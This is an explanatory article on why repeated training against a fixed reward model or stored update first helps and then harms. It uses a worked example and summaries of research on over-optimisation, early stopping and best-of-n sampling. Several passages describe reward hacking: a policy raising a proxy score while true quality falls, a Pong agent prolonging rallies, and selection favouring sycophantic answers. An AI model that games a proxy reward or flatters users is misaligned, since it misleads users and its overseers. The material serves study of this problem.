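# Repeated training on fixed learned error signals: why it can help at first and then do harm

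## What a learned error signal is, and what it means to keep it fixed

A learned error signal is feedback on how a machine-learning model should change. It comes from another trained model or from a limited sample of data, so it is partly wrong. The best-known example is the score from a reward model, which developers train on people's choices between pairs of answers and then use in place of people to grade a chatbot. Developers often keep the signal fixed, meaning that they compute it once, early in training, and go on using it. The model then tends to improve for a while and get worse afterwards. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) write that training against a fixed reward model almost always raises the score it gives, but that by people's own standards the answers improve only "for some initial period".

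Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models*, produced the same rise and fall with a much simpler signal. They measured how far each of a language model's weights, the adjustable numbers inside it, moved during the first 300 steps of training on mathematics problems. Then they moved the weights further in the same direction without further training. Accuracy on problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination peaked when the weights had moved about three times as far as in the original 300 steps, and then fell. The turning point, the amount of training after which true performance starts to drop, was equivalent to 900 steps.

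### Learning from an error

Suppose a navigation app predicts that a commute will take 20 minutes, and the drive takes 30. The error is 10 minutes. That drive may have been unusually slow, so the app moves its estimate only part of the way towards 30. The next day it makes a new prediction and measures a new error. Training a neural network works in much the same way, but with many more numbers. Each step compares the network's output with some standard and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that would have made the error smaller.

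In that example, a clock measured the error. Suppose instead that nobody can time every drive, so the app's engineers estimate a correction from five drives in one wet week. Those drives averaged 30 minutes, but the commute averages 27 over a whole year. The correction rightly raises the app's estimate of 20 minutes, but by three minutes too much because of the rain. The engineers can't tell from the 30-minute average alone how much of the correction is due to the rain.

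A reward model has the same problem on a larger scale. Coste and colleagues' reward models picked the preferred answer in 60 to 75% of the pairs held back for checking, compared with 50% for guessing. Human annotators often disagree with each other about a quarter of the time, so some of the error is in the labels themselves.

Verma (2026), in the practitioner's handbook *What Broke & Why*, distinguishes training against a learned judge from training against a program, such as a unit test or an exact-match check on a final answer. The second approach is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The program's verdict on one answer contains no estimation error, but anything developers estimate from a limited number of verdicts does. The 300-step weight change of Wang and colleagues therefore counts as a learned error signal, even though a program graded the answers.

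### Terms from reinforcement learning

Much of the evidence comes from reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things and receives scores instead of correct answers. The model being trained is called the policy, which is a rule for choosing outputs or actions. A rollout is one output, or one sequence of actions, that developers sample from a policy to train on. The RLHF Book describes reinforcement learning from human feedback in three steps. Developers first train a language model that can follow users' questions. They then collect human preferences and train a reward model on them. Finally, they optimise the language model by sampling rollouts and rating them with the reward model.

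The proxy score is the score that training optimises, and the gold score represents what the developers really want. Human judgements would be the natural gold score, but they are expensive, so Coste and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter reward model in place of human judges and trained proxy models of at most 1.3 billion parameters on its choices. Over-optimisation occurs when training raises the proxy score while the gold score falls.

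KL divergence measures how far a trained policy has moved from its starting policy. It is the logarithm of the ratio between an output's probability under the trained policy and its probability under the starting policy, averaged over many outputs of the trained policy. A result of zero means the two policies behave identically.

Rollouts are on-policy if the current policy produced them, and off-policy if an earlier version or a different model did. Every training step changes the policy, so saved rollouts become off-policy as soon as training on them begins. Staleness is how much the model has changed since the rollouts or the signal were produced.

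A value estimate, V, is a prediction of the score that a policy will get from a given starting point, such as a particular question. An output's advantage is r − V, where r is the output's score, so it measures how much better the output did than predicted. Training makes outputs with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. The baseline V is learned and has its own errors.

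### Four things that can stay fixed

A "fixed signal" may mean a fixed update, target, scorer or dataset, and these have quite different consequences.

A fixed update is a stored change that is applied regardless of the current estimate. The engineers write down "add four minutes" and the app adds four minutes every day. The estimate rises to 24, then to 28, passing the true value of 27, and keeps climbing. A model diverges when it gets worse on the true objective as training continues. This one diverges, and its error grows without limit. The weight change stored by Wang and colleagues is also a fixed update.

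With a fixed target, the engineers store "30 minutes" instead. Each day the app calculates the gap between 30 and its latest prediction and closes part of it. As the prediction approaches 30, the gap and the corrections shrink, so the error changes even though the label is fixed. But the label is three minutes above the true average, so the app's prediction settles there too, and more training on that label won't bring it down. Training a model on its own labels is more complicated because those labels contain the model's earlier mistakes.

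Sheng, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Can Be Recovered From Its Own Rollouts*, show how much this can matter for a language model. They saved the rollouts and rewards from a 1,000-step reinforcement-learning run, then retrained the starting model on the saved batches in their original order. When they repeated the original reinforcement-learning updates, accuracy on a set of mathematics problems rose at first and then fell to nearly zero by step 100. When they instead trained the model to imitate all the saved answers, right and wrong, without using the rewards, it stayed on average within 0.2 to 1.1 percentage points of the original run on four benchmarks.

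Their explanation is that imitation and reinforcement learning respond differently when the new model drifts slightly from the one that wrote the answers. Imitation pulls the new model back, more weakly as the two become more alike. In reinforcement learning, the baseline adds a term to the update that averages to zero while the two models match but pushes them further apart once they differ. The experiment compares fixed labels with fixed scored rollouts on the same material. It does not directly test feedback from a single early model, because the saved rollouts came from every stage of the run.

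A fixed scorer is a reward model whose weights no longer change. It still scores each new output, so the signal depends on what the policy does, and a policy whose scores stop improving is no longer reinforced. But the scorer's mistakes don't change either. If it overrates long answers at step 1, it will still overrate them at step 3,000, when the policy may be writing almost nothing but long answers.

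The remaining case is a fixed dataset from which developers recompute the signal. *SLAI T-Rex-V2* (2026), a report on training a language model for planning problems such as routing and scheduling, contains an example. The developers kept each batch of answers, with a right-or-wrong verdict on each, for up to four updates, and recalculated the advantages before every update. The advantages change with the policy's success rate, even though the verdicts stay the same. If a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, their advantages are 0.8 and −0.2 when the policy succeeds 20% of the time, and 0.1 and −0.9 when it succeeds 90% of the time. As a question becomes easier for the policy, training therefore reinforces right answers less and penalizes wrong ones more.

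Refreshing a signal means recomputing it from the current model, and it matters whether the refresh uses new data. The *SLAI T-Rex-V2* method estimates the current success rate by reweighting the stored answers according to how much more or less likely the model has become to write each one. It generates no new answers until the batch is finished, so any chance error in the original sample carries over into every recalculation.

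Refreshing a signal from old data can even be worse than leaving it alone. *Learning to Fold* (2026), an account of a robot that folds clothes, describes a network that predicts the chance of success during a fold. After the network was trained on past recordings, its predictions on those same recordings were "extreme and useless". The developer therefore saved each prediction at the time of the rollout, never recomputed it, and relied more on the final outcome as the prediction aged. The developer also saved predictions of how complete a fold was and never recomputed them, but gave them full weight at any age because they depend much less on which policy is doing the folding.

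### One use or many

One-shot use means applying a signal to make a single limited change or selection, then discarding or recomputing it. In best-of-n sampling, the standard example, the policy generates n answers to a question, the reward model scores them, and the user gets the highest-scoring one. The policy's weights do not change, so the next question starts from the same model.

Iterated training takes many steps or rounds on the same signal or the same data. Coste and colleagues, for example, ran proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an algorithm that makes repeated small changes to the policy, for 3,000 steps against the same reward models. Each step starts from the policy the previous one produced, so the effects of a mistake in the signal can accumulate.

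The harm may take time to appear. *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares runs with and without a mechanism that detects and corrects drift, over five passes through the training data. The mechanism made less than a point of difference during the first pass. Without it, the model's win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark that compares chatbot answers, fell between the second and fifth passes by 9.35 points with a smaller reward model and 8.10 points with a larger one.

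Even a scorer that is used only once can do harm if it chooses among too many answers. For best-of-n, the KL divergence from the original policy is log n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 0.19 for a choice between two answers and 8.4 for a choice among 12,500, the most that Coste and colleagues tried. With so many answers, the scorer's mistakes are far more likely to affect which one is chosen. With a quarter of the preference labels deliberately wrong, Coste and colleagues saw over-optimisation under best-of-n even when they averaged the scores of five reward models.

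### Three candidate explanations

The harm may come from too little data. Any finite sample contains accidents, like the rain in the five commutes. If the engineers drew a new sample for every correction, the accidents would differ each time and partly cancel. Reusing one sample repeats the same accident in the same direction, so the errors add up. Wang and colleagues explain their result similarly, saying that 300 steps give an imperfect estimate of where the weights are heading, and that the error grows as the estimate is extended further. If this explanation is right, a larger sample should postpone the turning point.

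A stale signal would produce a similar curve for a different reason. The signal was right, or nearly right, for the early model, but it no longer applies because the model has changed. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) found this problem in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* when they trained a reward model only on comparisons gathered at the beginning of training. In the video game Pong, the resulting player sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of events. The situations a player meets change as it learns, and the early comparisons had captured only part of the true reward.

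*You Only Need Minimal RLVR Training* (2026) measures this kind of drift. A direction of weight change fitted to the first 75 steps of a run had a similarity of 0.72 to the model's actual movement at first and 0.35 by step 500, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. By step 500, the predicted movement was also 2.7 times too long. Staleness accounts for only part of the falling similarity, because the direction also fits the noise in the first 75 steps, and that noise makes up less and less of the path as the run goes on.

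Both explanations can apply at once even when there is plenty of data. *Jesse Hoogland's Shortform* quotes researchers who point out that more data makes a reward model accurate on average over the situations that the data cover. Optimising a policy against the reward model then moves the policy into situations that the data hardly cover, where that average is little evidence of accuracy. A small error in the reward model can therefore occur alongside a large loss for the policy, which the researchers call "error-regret mismatch". A modest sample from the current model would help more here than a bigger one from the early model.

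Misspecification means that the signal measures the wrong thing, no matter how much data there is or how recent it is. Suppose the app times each drive from the garage exit to the office car park, but its users want to know when they will reach their desks. Even after a million perfectly timed drives, its estimate would be too short by the time it takes to walk from the car park to the desk. Training on the wrong quantity can still help early on, when a better estimate of the drive is also a better estimate of the whole journey, but do harm later. In the earlier reward-model experiments that Coste and colleagues build on, larger reward models and more preference data reduced over-optimisation but didn't eliminate it. Misspecification could explain the over-optimisation that remained, but so could a reward model trained only on the starting model's answers.

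## A small worked example: one correction applied many times

A short calculation can separate the effect of too little data from the effect of a stale signal. Let d be the change that would take a model from its starting weights to the best possible weights, in units chosen so that d has length 1. The engineer training the model doesn't know d and has to estimate it from n examples. The estimate is c = d + e, where e is noise that averages to zero over many samples. In the commuting app, d was 7 minutes, c was 10 minutes and e was the extra 3 minutes due to the rain.

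The squared distance between d and an estimate from a single example averages v, the total variance of the noise. Averaging n independent examples divides this by n, so the squared length of e averages r = v/n. At r = 1, the noise is typically as large as the correction. All the numbers below use v = 9.

### How far to follow a noisy correction

If the engineer moves the model a fraction s of the way along c, the remaining error is (1 − s)d − se. Squaring this and averaging over possible samples removes the cross term, because the noise averages to zero, and leaves:

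expected squared error = (1 − s)² + s²r

The first term measures the needed change that remains, and the second measures the noise added along with the change already made. With three examples, r is 3, so the correction is mostly noise. Moving a tenth of the way along it still cuts the first term from 1 to 0.81 and adds only 0.03 of noise. Small moves help because the noise term grows with the square of s, while the first term starts falling straight away.

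The error is lowest where its slope, −2(1 − s) + 2sr, is zero. This is at s = 1/(1 + r), where the error is r/(1 + r). Because the curve is a parabola, the error returns to its starting value of 1 at twice that distance, s = 2/(1 + r). With r = 3, the best step is a quarter of the way, and any step of less than half the way reduces the error on average. Using a poor signal once is therefore often safe if the step is small.

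McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, derived the same rule for one step of ordinary training. Their signal is the gradient, the direction in which the loss (the error that training tries to reduce) rises fastest, estimated from a batch of examples. The best step size is the best size without noise divided by 1 + B/n, where n is the batch size and B is what they call the gradient noise scale. If the loss curves equally in every direction, B is the variance of a single example's gradient divided by the squared length of the true gradient, so it corresponds to v. They warn that a step more than twice the best size may increase the loss.

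In real networks the noise scale can be very large. *OpenGNS* (Aach, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured it in more than 400 training runs. It reached about a million tokens (words or pieces of words) for GPT-style language models, tens of thousands of images for image classifiers, and hundreds of images for image generators. Noise and signal are about equal at these batch sizes, so a correction estimated from a smaller sample can be mostly noise even if the sample sounds large.

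### Applying the same update again and again

Suppose the engineer stores c and adds a tenth of it to the weights at every step, so that s = 1 after ten steps and 2 after twenty. With three examples, the error is lowest between the second and third steps, at about 0.75. It returns to 1 after five steps, then rises to 3 after ten and 13 after twenty.

With ninety examples, r is 0.1 and the correction is much better. The error falls to 0.09 after about nine steps and doesn't return to its starting value until just after step 18. It then keeps rising, to 1.4 at step 20 and 4.9 at step 30.

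With unlimited data, r is zero and the error is (1 − s)². The model reaches the optimum exactly at step 10 and then overshoots it. The error returns to its starting value by step 20, reaches four times that value by step 30, and keeps growing without bound. The correction has no noise and was exactly right for the starting model. It became wrong because the model moved, so all of the harm comes from staleness.

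More data therefore delays the harm from a fixed update but can't remove it. However large the sample, the turning point comes no later than s = 1, and the model is worse than at the start once s passes 2. These limits assume that c estimates the whole distance to the optimum. Wang and colleagues stored a weight change that covered only the start of a longer path, so accuracy kept improving at first when they extended that change.

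### Moving towards a fixed target

Now suppose the engineer instead stores target weights, equal to the starting weights plus c, and moves the model a tenth of the remaining distance towards them at every step. After k steps, s = 1 − 0.9ᵏ. The model moves along the same line as before, with the same error at each point, but its steps shrink and it never passes s = 1, where the error is r.

| Examples | r | Lowest error | Value of s at the lowest error | Final error, fixed target | Error at s = 3, fixed update |
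|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 3 | 31 |
| 9 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 13 |
| 90 | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.91 | 0.1 | 4.9 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 4 |

For a fixed target, the sample size determines whether training leaves the model farther from the optimum than it started. The model ends farther away with fewer than nine examples, at the same distance with exactly nine, and closer with more. In general, the dividing line is n = v. Training has a turning point for any finite sample, but the error added by training past it soon becomes trivial as the sample grows. It is 2.25 with three examples, 0.5 with nine and 0.009 with ninety.

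Recomputing the error from the same data still moves the model toward the same wrong point, because the average of the stored examples stays fixed even though the gap between it and the model changes at every step.

Ordinary training on one dataset works this way. *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares* (Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani, 2018) gives an exact formula for the expected error when gradient descent fits a linear regression to fixed data. When the curvature is 1 in every direction, the formula reduces to (1 − s)² + s²r, where s = 1 − e⁻ᵗ after training time t. The noise v is then the variance of the noise in one label times the number of weights, so a model with more weights needs more examples to reach the same r.

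### Drawing fresh data at every step

If the engineer draws n new examples at every step and moves a fraction a of the way towards their average, each step shrinks the old error and adds some new noise. The expected squared error M changes according to:

next M = (1 − a)²M + a²r

It settles where the two sides are equal, at ar/(2 − a). With three new examples per step and a = 0.1, this value is about 0.16, compared with a final error of 3 for a fixed target built from three examples. The error is lower with new examples because the noise in successive samples partly cancels.

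Statisticians have used the same formula in factory quality control for decades. Montana State University's *Exponentially Weighted Moving Average Control Charts* describes a running average, introduced by Roberts in 1959, that gives each new measurement a weight λ and shrinks the weights of older measurements as they age. The variance of this average settles at λ/(2 − λ) times the variance of one measurement.

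Using fresh data takes more examples. The model gets within about 1% of its floor after 30 steps, by which time the engineer has used 90 examples. Pooling those 90 into one fixed target would have given a final error of 0.1, lower than 0.16. A constant step size gradually reduces the weight of old samples, and at a = 0.1 the model is only as accurate as 57 pooled examples would make it. In this example, refreshing helps only because it brings in more data. It has no advantage over collecting the same amount at the start, because the optimum never moves and the old examples stay just as relevant.

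*Which Algorithmic Choices Matter at Which Batch Sizes?* (2019) derives the same kind of floor for a simple noisy model of training, and notes that larger steps reach the floor faster but also raise it. With r = 3 and a = 0.5, the floor is 1, so a model that starts at squared distance 1 makes no progress on average. Still larger steps leave it worse than it began, even though every sample is new.

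Shrinking the steps removes the floor. *No More Pesky Learning Rates* (2012) shows that the best fraction to move is the squared distance to the optimum divided by the sum of that squared distance and the noise variance. In this example, the fraction is a quarter on the first step, a fifth on the second, a sixth on the third, and so on. After 30 steps the error is 0.09, the same as the lowest error with all 90 examples pooled. In practice nobody knows the distance to the optimum, so a training algorithm has to estimate it.

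The rule also explains why a signal that was good enough early in training may be too noisy later. When the squared distance has fallen from 1 to 0.25, the same noise is four times as large relative to what is left to correct. McCandlish and colleagues saw this in an image classifier trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Its noise scale ranged from 2,000 to 100,000 images during the main phase of training and went even higher towards the end.

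### When the correction comes from a scorer

A reward model gives a score instead of a correction, and training changes the policy to raise that score. How the score changes with the policy's output determines whether training behaves like a fixed update or a fixed target.

Suppose the score is linear, so that moving one unit in the direction of c always adds the same number of points. The direction of improvement is then c everywhere, so every training step adds the same change, which is called a fixed update. If a scorer gave the commuting app one point for each extra minute it predicted, training would keep raising the prediction forever, no matter how many drives the engineers had used to decide that longer predictions were better.

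A score with a maximum acts as a fixed target. If the score is minus half the squared distance to some point, its gradient is the gap between that point and the current model, so the correction shrinks as the model gets closer. A scorer that gave the app its best mark at 30 minutes would have the same effect as the stored 30-minute label.

Adding a penalty for moving away from the starting model gives the linear score a maximum. If the penalty is β/2 times the squared distance from the start, the model stops at s = 1/β. Setting β to 1 + r would stop it at the point of lowest expected error, but the engineer would need a good estimate of r.

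A learned scorer may be nearly linear around the starting model and have a maximum far from it. Training then repeats nearly the same update for a long time before it settles. Knowing that a scorer's weights are frozen is therefore not enough to predict how much damage further training will do.

### Stopping early

For both a fixed update and a fixed target, the obvious remedy is to stop near the turning point. Ali and colleagues trace this idea to Strand's 1974 work on ill-posed inverse problems, in which small errors in the data can cause large errors in the answer. Morgan and Bourlard applied it to neural networks in 1989.

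Khapra's Indian Institute of Technology Madras lecture *Early stopping* describes the usual procedure. Developers track the model's error on validation data, which they keep out of training, and choose a "patience" of p steps. If the validation error hasn't improved for p steps, they stop training and go back to the model from p steps earlier.

Finding the turning point requires the separate data. With a fixed target built from three examples, the distance to the target falls to zero while the true error rises from 0.75 to 3. An engineer who watched only the training error would see steady progress. For the same reason, developers who train against a learned scorer can't find the turning point by watching that scorer.

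Early stopping does about as well as ridge regression, which adds a penalty on large weights to the training objective. Ali and colleagues found that, with the best settings for each, the expected error of early stopping was at most 1.22 times that of ridge. In the worked example the two are equally good, because both can bring the model to s = 1/(1 + r).

In some problems, stopping early also greatly reduces the data needed. *Minimax Optimal Early-Stopped Gradient Descent for Gaussian Mixture Classification* (2026) proves that, in certain regimes, early-stopped training is as accurate as any method can be, while models that fit every training label can need exponentially more examples to match it. *Dynamics of neural scaling laws in random feature regression* (2026) finds that training should stop earlier in noisy conditions, because further training accumulates noise without recovering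 more structure from the data.

### Corrections that arrive late

An error signal can also be a few steps old, which falls between always current and never recomputed. This can happen when engineers train one network on many machines, because a machine may finish calculating a gradient after the others have changed the weights.

Giladi, Shpigel Nacson and colleagues (2019) showed in *At Stability's Edge* that when every gradient is τ steps old and the curvature is 1, training is stable only if the step size is below 2 sin(π/(4τ + 2)). This limit is 2 with no delay, 1 with a delay of one step and about 0.15 with a delay of ten, and it shrinks towards zero as the delay grows. At the step size of 0.1 used above, the model still settles on the optimum when its corrections are 15 steps old. At 16 steps, it overshoots by more each time and the error grows without bound. More data would not help,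 because the calculation contains no noise.

Giladi and colleagues checked the result on VGG-11, an image-classification network. They trained it with no delays for 10,000 passes through the data, until it had settled, and then introduced delays to find the largest step size at which it stayed where it was. As the theory predicts, this maximum was roughly inversely proportional to the delay.

A limited delay does much less harm if the steps are small enough. Arjevani, Shamir and Srebro (2018), in *A Tight Convergence Analysis for Stochastic Gradient Descent with Delayed Updates*, studied bowl-shaped losses like the example's. Without noise, a delay of τ steps can make training as slow as if it used only one gradient in every τ. With fresh noise at each step, the delay slows the early approach to the optimum but hardly matters in the long run, when noise accounts for most of the error. *The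 Error-Feedback Framework* (2019) extends this result to smooth losses in general.

In large language models, the effect of a short delay depends heavily on the training algorithm. In *One-Step Gradient Delay is Not a Barrier*, Zmushko, Petrov and colleagues (2026) trained a 360-million-parameter model with gradients that were one step old. The delay raised the model's final loss by 0.278 with AdamW, a widely used algorithm, but by only 0.012 with a newer one called Muon. With Muon and a correction for the delay, a 10-billion-parameter model reached the same final loss as one trained without delay. Developers can therefore manage a one-step delay. A fixed update is much harder to manage because it becomes one step older with every step of training.

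### What the example leaves out

The example assumes that the loss curves equally in all directions, but in real models it doesn't. In Ali and colleagues' formula, training for time t covers a fraction 1 − e⁻ᵗʰ of the distance to the target in a direction with curvature h. By the time the model has gone 95% of the way where h = 1, it has gone only 3% of the way where h = 0.01. The noise in the final estimate also has 100 times the variance in the flatter direction. Each direction therefore has its own turning point, and any single stopping time is a compromise between them. Overall performance may still be improving after the estimate has started to get worse in some directions.

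Neural networks can also depart from the simple rise and fall in performance. *A Data-dependent Early Stopping Rule using Rademacher Complexity with L1-norm* (2026) reports that a model's error on new data may rise and then fall again, typically when the model has far more parameters than training examples. A developer who stopped training when the error first started to rise would miss the later improvement.

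Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026), in *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?*, found networks that needed no early stopping. They trained image classifiers on 5,600 correctly labelled pictures of cats and dogs and 1,400 randomly labelled pictures of cars. Smaller and shallower networks eventually got worse at telling new cats from new dogs as they memorised the random labels. Larger, deeper networks did best at this task after memorising all the random labels. It is unclear how these networks keep the memorised noise from spoiling their other predictions.

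Boncoraglio and Zdeborová also solved a simpler case exactly, using a kernel method, which makes predictions from a fixed measure of similarity between examples. Whether early stopping helped depended on the similarity measure and the share of random labels. For one measure, it helped only when more than about 26% of the labels were random. The ratio of examples to input dimensions did not affect this threshold, but it did affect how much accuracy the model lost by training too long. This agrees in one respect with the worked example, where, for a fixed target, a larger sample reduces the harm from overtraining but does not remove the turning point.

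The noise in this example averages to zero, so the example contains no misspecification. Suppose the signal also has a systematic error b, at right angles to the needed change. The squared length of b then adds to r, and no amount of data reduces this added term. If the squared length is 2, training toward a fixed target doubles the model's squared distance from the optimum relative to the start, even with unlimited examples.

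Finally, the optimum and the data in the example stay fixed as the model learns. In reinforcement learning the data change, and a reward model may become less accurate as the policy moves away from its starting point. In the example, e would then grow as the model moved, and the error could start rising earlier than the formula predicts.

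## Optimising against a fixed reward model

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) first systematically measured what happens when training continues against a fixed reward model. They fitted simple formulas to the rise and fall of the gold score, which can be used to calculate where the score peaks and what moves the peak. Most later work on over-optimisation, including that of Coste and colleagues, copies their design.

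### The experiment

Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters to produce their gold scores. It scored pairs of answers from the starting policy, and the researchers marked the higher-scoring answer in each pair as preferred. They made 100,000 of these comparisons and kept back 10% for checking.

They then trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on the remaining 90,000 comparisons. Each proxy stayed fixed while they optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter language model against it, by best-of-n sampling or by reinforcement learning with PPO. With both methods, the gold score rose and later fell, while the proxy score kept rising.

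One of their test questions was "What is full of holes but still holds water?" These are some of the answers that a 12-million-parameter proxy ranked highest as the number of candidates grew:

| Candidates (n) | Highest-ranked answer | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A ramble about mussels and clams | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 30 | Something for stirring liquid | 0.65 | −0.15 |
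| 100 to 1,000 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 to 10,000 | A bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The right answer appeared among the first ten candidates and then lost to worse ones. Results for single questions vary erratically, and the smooth rise and fall appears only in averages over many questions. In the last row, the gold model scored the pothole above the sponge, so it makes mistakes too. Gao and colleagues measured how far the proxies depart from the gold model, and they note that any gap between the gold labels and what people want would be additional.

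### Two curves and their turning points

Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the starting one. For small changes KL divergence grows with the square of the distance moved, so d behaves like an ordinary distance. Gao and colleagues found that these formulas fit the gain in gold score:

best-of-n: gain = d(a − bd)

reinforcement learning: gain = d(a − b log d)

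The logarithm is natural, and the constants a and b depend on the method and the reward model. Roughly, a describes how fast the policy improves at first, and b describes how quickly the improvement wears off.

For best-of-n, the slope of the curve is a − 2bd, so the gain peaks at d = a/(2b), where it is a²/(4b). It falls back to zero at d = a/b, which is twice the distance of the peak and four times the KL divergence. In the worked example, moving a fraction s along a noisy correction reduced the squared error by s(2 − (1 + r)s), which is also a parabola. This doesn't prove that the cause is the same, since a parabola is the simplest curve that rises and then falls.

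For reinforcement learning, the slope of the gain is a − b log d − b, which is zero at the turning point, d = e^(a/b − 1). The gain there is bd. It falls to zero at e (about 2.7) times that distance, where the KL divergence is about 7.4 times its value at the turning point.

Gao and colleagues show a and b only as points on graphs, but OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* gives a typical figure for the turning point. In tasks such as summarisation, reinforcement learning usually reached a KL divergence of about 10 nats (the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms) before the true objective began to fall. At that point d is √10, or 3.16, so a/b must be 1 + log 3.16, or 2.15. With that ratio, the formula implies that the gain is 85% of its peak at 2.5 nats and has fallen back to 61% at 40 nats. By 74 nats the policy is no better than it was at the start. Stopping well before the turning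 point therefore gives up little of the gain.

Larger reward models had a smaller *b*, and in reinforcement learning the same value of *a* fit the results for every size. The turning point is very sensitive to *b* because it depends exponentially on *a*/*b*. Reducing *b* by 14% in the calculation above would move the turning point from 10 nats to 20 and raise the peak gain by 22%. All the reward models learned from the same 90,000 comparisons, so the amount of data can't explain the difference between them.

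Policy size mattered much less. A 6-billion-parameter policy started better than the 1.2-billion one and gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. The position of this peak seems to depend mainly on the reward model.

The best-of-n formula is better supported than the reinforcement-learning formula. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from data on up to 1,000 candidates, or about 6 nats, and its predictions held when they then ran the experiment with up to 60,000, or 10 nats. The reinforcement-learning formula has an infinite slope at d = 0, which can't be right, but they kept it because the alternatives they tried fitted or extrapolated less well.

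*Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings* (2026) warns against inferring a later downturn from early measurements. It analyses the gain as a series in powers of d close to the starting policy. A positive first coefficient and a negative second one mean that the gain is levelling off, but not that it will eventually fall. A parabola fitted to the first few points of a run will always have a turning point if the curve bends downward, whether or not the real curve has one. The paper recommends measuring the gain directly over the range that matters.

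### Best-of-n as one-shot use

Because best-of-n sampling changes no weights, an error in choosing one answer does not affect the next. The number of candidates, n, also limits how far the method can optimise, since at large n each doubling of n adds only about 0.69 nats of KL divergence. Reaching 10 nats takes about 60,000 candidates, and reaching 20 takes about 1.3 billion. Coste and colleagues needed roughly 700 hours on A100 processors to generate and score 12,500 answers to each of 1,000 questions. At the same rate, reaching 20 nats for the same questions would take about 74 million hours.

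The limit applies to individual answers too. An answer can be selected only if it is among the n candidates, so selection can make it at most n times as likely. If the starting model writes some string of nonsense once in ten trillion answers, best-of-60,000 would return it at most once in about 170 million questions, even if the reward model gives it an absurdly high score. Reinforcement learning has no such limit, because each step starts from the policy the previous step produced. If an early step makes a partial version of the nonsense more common, later steps can build on it, and the policy may end up writing the nonsense every time.

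Best-of-n can still do harm within its limit, because a larger n concentrates the choice on the very top of the reward model's ranking. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) shows that the method weights each answer by the fraction of answers it outscores, raised to the power n − 1. An answer that outscores 90% of the others becomes 3.9 times as likely under best-of-10. Under best-of-100, that answer is almost never chosen, while one that outscores 99% becomes 37 times as likely. So a reward model can be right about most answers and still cause harm at large n, if bad answers are over-represented in its top 1%. The paper is about sycophancy, meaning answers that agree with a user's false belief.

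In *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026) work out when this happens for questions that have a right answer. Best-of-n succeeds only if the highest-scoring right answer scores above the highest-scoring wrong one. Suppose the scores of right answers and of wrong answers each follow a bell curve. The highest of n draws from a bell curve lies about √(2 log n) standard deviations above its average. The top score therefore usually comes from the group with the higher average when n is small, but from the group with the wider spread when n is large, even if that group's average is lower.

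If right answers average m points more than wrong ones, and the standard deviation of the wrong ones is g points larger, the two maxima draw level at roughly:

n = e^(m²/2g²)

When m = 1 and the standard deviation for right answers is 1, the crossover comes at about 3,000 candidates if the standard deviation for wrong answers is 1.25, and at about 7 if it is 1.5. The formula is only a guide to scale, and Yano and colleagues don't present it as the exact best n.

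They also turn it into a stopping rule. Nobody knows during the process which candidates are correct, so the rule fits two overlapping bell curves to the reward model's scores and treats the curve with the higher average as the correct answers' scores. This is reasonable if the reward model is right more often than not, but the rule would mislabel the two groups on a question where wrong answers score higher on average.

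### Why equal KL divergence does not mean equal optimisation

Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n, both to improve the policy and to over-optimise it. KL divergence counts every change in the policy's behaviour, including changes that affect neither reward model's score, so the larger divergence that reinforcement learning reaches before the gold score falls does not necessarily make it safer.

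Suppose a policy begins half of its answers with "Sure" and half with "Certainly", and training happens to make it always choose "Sure". This adds log 2, or 0.69 nats, of KL divergence, slightly more than choosing the best of four answers, without making the answers better or worse. Ten independent habits of this kind would add 6.9 nats, as much as choosing the best of 2,700. Best-of-n adds no KL divergence of this kind because it changes the distribution only through the ranking. Conversely, a well-aimed change can alter behaviour a great deal with very little KL divergence.

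KL divergence also grows differently under the two methods. In reinforcement learning without a KL penalty, it grew approximately with the square of the number of steps, so d grew roughly in proportion to training time. The reinforcement-learning curve can therefore be read as showing the effect on a policy of repeated steps against one scorer.

The methods looked much more alike when Gao and colleagues compared them at equal proxy scores instead. Reinforcement learning started with a larger gap between proxy and gold scores, but it reached a higher peak gold score than best-of-n. Iterated training therefore got more out of the same reward model, if it was stopped in time. But in WebGPT, a system that answers questions by browsing the web, OpenAI found that best-of-64 did better than the reinforcement-learning model, perhaps partly because 64 attempts could visit many more websites.

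### Random error or unfamiliar answers

Gao and colleagues give a reason to doubt that noise in the reward model's scores causes the fall. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, and both the gold score and the noise are normally distributed. Choosing answers with high proxy scores then raises both, in proportion to their variances. If the variances are equal, each extra point of proxy score comes with half a point of gold score on average. The gold score therefore rises more slowly than the proxy score, but on average it doesn't fall.

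This differs from the worked example, where noise alone produced a turning point because a single error pushed the weights in the same wrong direction at every step. Here each answer has its own independent error, and selecting on it only makes the choice more random. A real reward model probably lies somewhere in between, because an error such as a mistaken preference for long answers affects thousands of answers at once.

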